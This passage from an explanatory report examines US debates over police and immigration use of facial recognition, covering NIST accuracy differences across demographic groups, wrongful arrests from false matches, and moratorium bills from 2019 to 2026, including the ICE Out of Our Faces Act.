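The verification results still matter for police searches because many search programs repeat the one-to-one comparison for each stored photograph. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the differences between groups then carry over to searches, and that they grow if the affected group is common in both the database and the searches.

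Accuracy has improved greatly since 2019, but large differences between groups remain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best algorithm in NIST's tests with 1.6 million mugshots missed a person who was in the database in about 1 in 2,000 searches, and wrongly named someone in about 1 in 300 searches for people who were not in it. In verification results from March 2025, the ten best algorithms averaged about 23 times as many false matches for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe.

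NIST updated its explanation of the search results in December 2025. In the examples it highlights, West African women had about 19 times as many false alarms as Eastern European women, and East Asian women had about 200 times as many. Part of the second gap comes from the test database, which held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. Another algorithm's rates were all within three times its rate for Eastern European women. NIST says that leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still distribute their errors unevenly, and that some developers have dealt with the problem. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), one of the developers that did well in 2019, announced in August that it had achieved top performance in the latest search test.

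Brendan Klare, the 2012 study's lead author, is now chief scientist at a facial recognition company. He told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice his company has found a difference of only about 1.5 times between racial groups. He has an obvious interest in reporting a low number, but he may also know more than outsiders about how the software performs for customers.

None of these tests shows how well police searches work, because the test photos are much better than those police often have. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best mugshot algorithm missed matches at about 18 times the rate when it compared a kiosk photo with a stored visa photo. A dark image from a shop's security camera would be even harder to match. Friedman added that vendors may submit different software to NIST than they sell to police, and that some police databases are far larger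 than NIST's.

### The case for police use

Supporters of police facial recognition mainly argue that its leads solve crimes. According to Vumetric's *Regulating facial recognition technology?* (2021), Cedric Alexander, a former member of President Obama's policing task force, told the 2021 hearing that it could "even save lives," though he did not want constitutional rights sacrificed for that. New York's police made 2,878 arrests from facial recognition leads in the first five years they used it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. Federal agents used it to find people who broke into the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

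These examples show that the technology is of some use to police, but not how much, because arrest counts don't measure how many of the people arrested were guilty or how many police would have found anyway. Friedman, who took the benefits seriously, complained that the public had "nothing but anecdote." Agencies often lacked the data too. Congress's auditors told the hearing that 14 federal agencies had used facial recognition in criminal investigations and that 13 of them did not track which outside systems their employees used, according to EPTA's *Facial Recognition Technology*.

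A better argument for police use, though one that gets less attention, is that eyewitness identification is also unreliable. Friedman noted that mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to 69 percent of the wrongful convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. Unlike a witness's memory, a facial recognition search leaves a record that lawyers can examine if police disclose it. But police often show the software's candidate to a witness, so a search can also lead to a mistaken identification.

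The industry replied that critics had misread the accuracy studies. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, argued that NIST's 2019 results showed facial recognition working far better across racial groups than the public had heard. This is fair for the best algorithms, but NIST did find differences in the majority, and a police department may have bought one of those.

Police departments also point to human review as a safeguard. New York's rules treat a match as a lead that cannot justify an arrest by itself, and the FBI requires trained examiners and further evidence. Review would limit the harm of false matches if officers reliably caught the software's mistakes, but the Federation of American Scientists found that people miss many of them, partly because people and software struggle with the same difficult pictures. It also found that people are worse at recognizing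 faces of other races. People also tend to trust a computer's answer. Trained examiners do better, so Friedman wanted each match checked by more than one trained officer, none of whom had a role in the investigation.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, preferred rules to a ban. Its *Statement to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform Regarding Facial Recognition* (2019) called bans and moratoriums "misguided" because they would make police less effective. Tolman and Feeney also preferred regulation, but their views were much closer to the coalition's. Tolman, who led the conservative group Right on Crime and testified at the hearing, thought police should usually need reasonable suspicion before a search. Feeney, of the libertarian Cato Institute, told the subcommittee that legislation could address the most worrying uses without hampering innovation.

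Friedman's conditions were the strictest. He wanted elected officials to approve each system, a judge to issue a warrant before each search, and police to use the technology only for serious crimes such as murder, rape and child kidnapping. He thought police should not use it until such rules existed, except perhaps in controlled experiments. This was in effect a moratorium, but unlike the coalition's, it had a stated condition for ending.

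Friedman and the coalition disagreed mostly about whether police would obey the rules. Friedman pointed to DNA, which Congress had regulated with some care. Lee replied, in effect, that "history and recent abuses" gave little reason to expect responsible use. The 2016 audit figures are consistent with either view. Police may be unwilling to supervise themselves, or it may be that hardly any legislature had yet required them to try.

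## Bans, safeguards and bills, 2019 to 2026

On June 3, 2019, two years before Lee's testimony, the Leadership Conference joined the ACLU and dozens of other groups in requesting a moratorium that did have a condition for ending. Their letter to Elijah Cummings and Jim Jordan, the leading Democrat and Republican on the House Oversight and Reform Committee, asked Congress to halt facial recognition for law enforcement and immigration enforcement, and to stop federal grants for it, until Congress had fully debated which uses to permit, if any. Gutierrez (2019) published the text for another signer in *LGBT Tech Signs ACLU Coalition Letter Calling for Federal Moratorium*.

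The letter's main example was the FBI, which could search more than 400 million photographs, including passport pictures and driver's licenses from over fifteen states, and had no public policy requiring a warrant. Members of both parties had raised objections at a recent hearing, and the conservative group FreedomWorks also signed the letter.

However, the condition for ending the moratorium was vague. A "full debate" could end within a week without producing new rules. The signers also wrote that the technology should not advance until people's rights "can be fully safeguarded," which might never happen.

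On February 17, 2021, the Leadership Conference and more than 40 other organizations took the request to President Biden in a letter. They asked him to halt all federal use of facial recognition and other biometric technology, stop state and local governments from spending federal money on it, and support a bill to put the moratorium into law (ACLU, 2021). The bill mattered because a later president could undo an executive order.

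This demand was much broader than the 2019 one, which covered only law enforcement and immigration enforcement. Taken literally, it would have stopped all federal use of one-to-one verification as well as police searches. Federal agencies were still using facial recognition three years later.

### The Moratorium Act

Democrats in both chambers of Congress had already introduced a bill of the kind the signers wanted, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. They introduced it on June 25, 2020, the day after the ACLU publicized Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit. The House was due to pass the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, a wider police reform bill, on June 25 as well, according to Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office (*Jayapal Joins Colleagues In Introducing Bicameral Legislation to Ban Government Use*, 2020).

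The Moratorium Act would prohibit federal agencies from using facial recognition and other biometric technology, such as voice and gait recognition, until Congress passed a new law to allow it. Any federal law lasts until Congress changes it, so this condition does little to limit the ban. Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020) carried a statement from supporters who called the bill a ban with no time limit.

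The bill's sponsors described it differently when they reintroduced it in June 2021. Senator Jeff Merkley said the halt should last until the technology was "ready for primetime," with safeguards in place, while Senator Bernie Sanders said Congress must ban the technology for all law enforcement. Both quotations appear in *Jayapal and Lawmakers Introduce Bicameral Legislation*, from the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal. The coalition's phrase that month, "a ban or moratorium," also left open whether the halt should be permanent.

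The bill would withhold certain federal grants from any state or local government that did not adopt its own moratorium, but it would not directly prohibit state and local police from using facial recognition. The 2020 version applied to Byrne grants, which the Justice Department gives to local law enforcement. A city could keep using facial recognition if it gave up the grant, so the pressure would be greatest on departments that depended on federal money. The bill would also prohibit spending federal funds on biometric surveillance systems.

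Courts could not admit information that an agency had collected in violation of the act. People could sue if an agency had used their biometric data unlawfully, and state attorneys general could also enforce the law. These provisions would give federal agencies a strong reason to comply. They would probably do little for someone like Williams, though, because a city police department that used its own money would not violate the federal prohibition.

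States and cities could still pass their own laws on facial recognition, so a city could keep a stricter ban, such as San Francisco's.

The Leadership Conference is missing from the sponsors' lists of endorsers for the first three versions of the bill. The 2020 list has 13 groups, and the 2021 list has 30 groups and the researcher Joy Buolamwini. *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023) lists 24 groups. The 2021 absence is the most surprising, because the coalition had asked Biden four months earlier to support legislation like this. The sponsors also cited the call for a moratorium that more than 40 groups had made earlier in June. The coalition had released that joint statement with Upturn and New America's Open Technology Institute, which both endorsed the bill.

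This does not mean the coalition opposed the bill. Upturn and Free Press endorsed it in 2021 but are missing from the 2023 list, and there is no sign that either changed its mind. Free Press's advocacy arm endorsed a narrower bill in 2026. The coalition may have been slow to approve an endorsement, or the sponsors may not have asked for one.

The 2020 version of the bill failed to advance, according to Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*. None of the sponsors named in the releases from 2020 to 2023 was a Republican, although members of both parties had expressed concern in 2019.

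### Bagchi's testimony

On March 8, 2024, the coalition gave written testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights, a federal body that investigates discrimination and advises Congress and the president. K.J. Bagchi, who then ran the Center, wrote that facial recognition threatens civil rights and should not be used, and that agencies must adopt safeguards if they use it anyway. *Testimony of K.J. Bagchi Before the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights* (2024) repeats the six concerns from the 2021 joint statement and extends them to housing and immigration.

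Bagchi took most of the safeguards from the White House budget office's draft AI rules for federal agencies. An agency would have to show that a system was not biased before using it. It would also have to assess the likely impact, test the system in realistic conditions, get an independent evaluation and keep monitoring the results. Bagchi wanted staff training, consultation with affected groups and a remedy for people whom the system harmed.

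A coalition can consistently oppose a technology and also ask for rules in case the government keeps it. In 2024, agencies were using facial recognition and the White House was drafting rules, so a coalition that asked only for a ban would have had little influence on those rules. But the safeguards do not answer all of the coalition's objections, since testing for bias, for example, does not stop police from tracking protesters.

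The testimony is also unclear about whether the objection covered all facial recognition systems. Bagchi closed by saying that a system should be banned "if" it threatens civil rights, which implies that some systems might not, but earlier he had treated the threat as established.

His evidence on federal agencies was mostly about poor oversight. Congress's auditors had found that the Justice and Homeland Security Departments used facial recognition without requiring staff training, and that some agencies had no specific policy to protect civil rights. He also cited CBP One, a phone app for asylum seekers, which immigration advocates said had failed to detect the faces of people with darker skin. Unlike a false match, this failure kept people out of the asylum process because the app could not register their faces.

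The worst harms he described were seven wrongful arrests by state or local police, but the federal rules he recommended would not have applied to those departments.

### The wrongful arrests

Nijeer Parks was one of the seven. In early 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, had a fake ID that a suspect had left at a crime scene. A facial recognition search of its photograph pointed to Parks, and officers went to his grandmother's house to look for him. Parks assumed it was a misunderstanding and went to the police station to clear his name. The police handcuffed him and held him for 11 days.

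The charges included aggravated assault, shoplifting and leaving the scene of a crime, and the police accused him of almost hitting one of their cars. According to Bagchi, the facial recognition result was the only evidence that the prosecutors and judge had. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, reported in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that the police had not waited for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Prosecutors took nearly a year to drop the charges.

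In Michael Oliver's case, also from 2019, police had the victim's identification as well as a facial recognition match, but both were wrong. A man in Detroit had reached into someone's car, grabbed the person's phone and thrown it. Oliver, who was 25, had arms covered in tattoos, with dozens more than the man in the picture police had searched with. His case lasted months before a judge dismissed it. Oliver learned only afterward that facial recognition had led to his arrest, so he could not have challenged the search while defending himself.

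Bagchi acknowledged the victim's mistake, but the software may have contributed to it. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to photo lineups that placed someone the software had chosen among filler photos of people who looked less like the suspect. Police can follow the standard advice to confirm a match and still get worthless confirmation. Wessler (2024) makes the same argument in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*.

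After Oliver's arrest, Detroit-area prosecutors began requiring corroborating evidence and approval from their office's leaders in facial recognition cases, according to Bagchi. In February 2023, Detroit police nevertheless arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, based on a false match. They held her for 11 hours before releasing her on a $100,000 bond, and she then went to a hospital with contractions.

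Detroit has since adopted a better rule under its settlement with Robert Williams, which bars officers from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has enacted a similar protection. Yu and Wessler list no Detroit arrest later than Woodruff's. This is encouraging but not strong evidence that the rule works, because these cases can take years to become public.

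The highest recent count of known wrongful arrests is 15, published in June in the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The organization had counted 14 in April. Earlier totals are lower mainly because fewer cases were public. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) cited a Washington Post finding of at least eight. Sources also differ on which cases to count. Bagchi's list includes Harvey Murphy, whom Houston police arrested after loss prevention staff for two retailers ran the search, but the ACLU's April list does not.

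The true number of cases is almost certainly higher than the 15 known. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. The detectives did not check whether she could have been there. Her case became the fourteenth on the ACLU's list in April 2026, almost five years after her arrest. Supporters of the technology could reasonably say that 15 known cases is a small number beside the thousands of arrests that have come from facial recognition leads.

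More cases are reaching the courts. In September 2026, Angela Lipps of Tennessee, who also spent six months in jail, sued the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives over her AI-aided arrest (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

Bagchi repeated a claim that the first seven people known to have been wrongfully arrested were all Black. Nine of the first ten were Black, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. The ACLU's list now includes several white people, including Kimberlee Williams, but most are still Black. The pattern fits the coalition's argument about disparate impact, but it can't show how much of the disparity comes from the software and how much from police practice.

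In nearly all the cases with a detailed public account, officers would have cleared the person by doing ordinary police work, such as waiting for a lab result, looking at a suspect's arms or asking where someone lived. Supporters of regulation can point out that a rule requiring independent evidence would have prevented most of these arrests. The coalition's best reply is that departments already had policies against arresting people on a match alone, and officers made the arrests anyway. Detroit's rule is a fairer test of regulation than those policies, because it applies when officers ask for a warrant.

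### The September 2024 briefing

The Commission on Civil Rights published its report in September 2024 and quoted the coalition's testimony. The Commission was concerned, among other things, that facial recognition's accuracy varied widely, leading to discrimination and civil rights violations in law enforcement. The coalition described the findings in *Advocates Ring Alarm on Civil Rights Abuses of Facial Recognition Technology*, its account of a press briefing that the Center and the Education Fund held that month.

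The two staff members who spoke took different positions. Tierra Bradford, who worked on justice reform, said police should not use facial recognition to identify suspects at all. Frank Torres, the Center's AI and privacy fellow, said police must assess any such technology and put safeguards in place before using it, and that "sometimes" this means not using it. Bradford's rule would end searches like those that led to Parks's and Oliver's arrests, while Torres's would allow them if the system passed the assessment.

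Developers often make a biased algorithm more accurate by collecting more data, but Elizabeth Daniel Vasquez, a guest from Brooklyn Defender Services, warned that this data would come from the communities that police already watch most closely. She was as concerned about what police collect and how long they keep it as about false matches.

Tawana Petty, a Detroit organizer and another guest, said her city had nearly half of the known misidentification cases. That was about right when three of the seven known cases were in Detroit, but by April 2026 Detroit had three of 14. Petty also described a case in which license plate surveillance led police to impound the wrong car for more than three weeks. As a guest, she was not committing the coalition to a position on license plate readers.

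### The ICE Out of Our Faces Act

In February 2026, sponsors of a facial recognition bill listed the coalition as an endorser for the first time. The bill, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, applies to immigration agents, not local police. It would ban Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) from acquiring or using facial recognition and other biometric identification systems. The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026) lists eight endorsers, including the Center. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, the Center's vice president, called the bill essential to start restraining a surveillance state aimed at immigrants, communities of color and people who speak up for their neighbors.

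The sponsors were responding largely to Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph someone's face with a phone and search several government databases for it. Agents used it in Minnesota in early 2026, during an operation that the city of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that agents scanned people without first knowing whether those people were citizens. ICE does not let people opt out and keeps the data for 15 years, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026), another endorser. In September 2025, Senator Edward Markey had asked ICE to stop using the app, and he asked again in November after getting no answer.

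Such an app could be useful because immigration agents need to know whom they are dealing with, and a quick, correct match could spare a citizen from detention. But an agent on the street has less chance to catch a mistake than a detective, who can spend days checking a lead, because the agent may detain someone within minutes of a false match. The app also searches whole databases, which makes a false match more likely.

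Besides taking away the app, the bill would bar immigration officers from using information from a biometric system that someone else operates, according to the text quoted in *"ICE Out of Our Faces Act" would ban ICE and CBP use* (Brodkin, 2026). Without this provision, agents could ask a local police department to run the search for them. The agencies would also have to delete the data they had already collected.

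| | Moratorium Act | ICE Out of Our Faces Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who could not use the technology | All federal agencies | Immigration officers, including those of ICE and CBP |
| State and local police | Would risk losing certain federal grants unless their government adopted a moratorium | No grant condition in the sponsors' summary |
| Data already collected | No deletion rule in the sponsors' summary | Agencies must delete it |
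| Who could go to court | Individuals and state attorneys general | Individuals and state attorneys general |

Several endorsers saw the bill as a first step. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called immigration enforcement "a great place to start" and wanted the whole federal government to stop using the technology.

Sponsors reintroduced the wider bill in September 2026, now citing Mobile Fortify among their reasons. Its terms were much the same as in 2020: a federal prohibition that only Congress could lift, conditions on grants, limits on evidence and a right to sue. This time the Leadership Conference was among the backers, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026), a news agency report. The coalition had urged Biden to support this kind of legislation more than five years earlier.

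Congress has passed neither bill, and both will lapse when its current term ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, but President Trump could veto any bill that restricts his immigration agencies.
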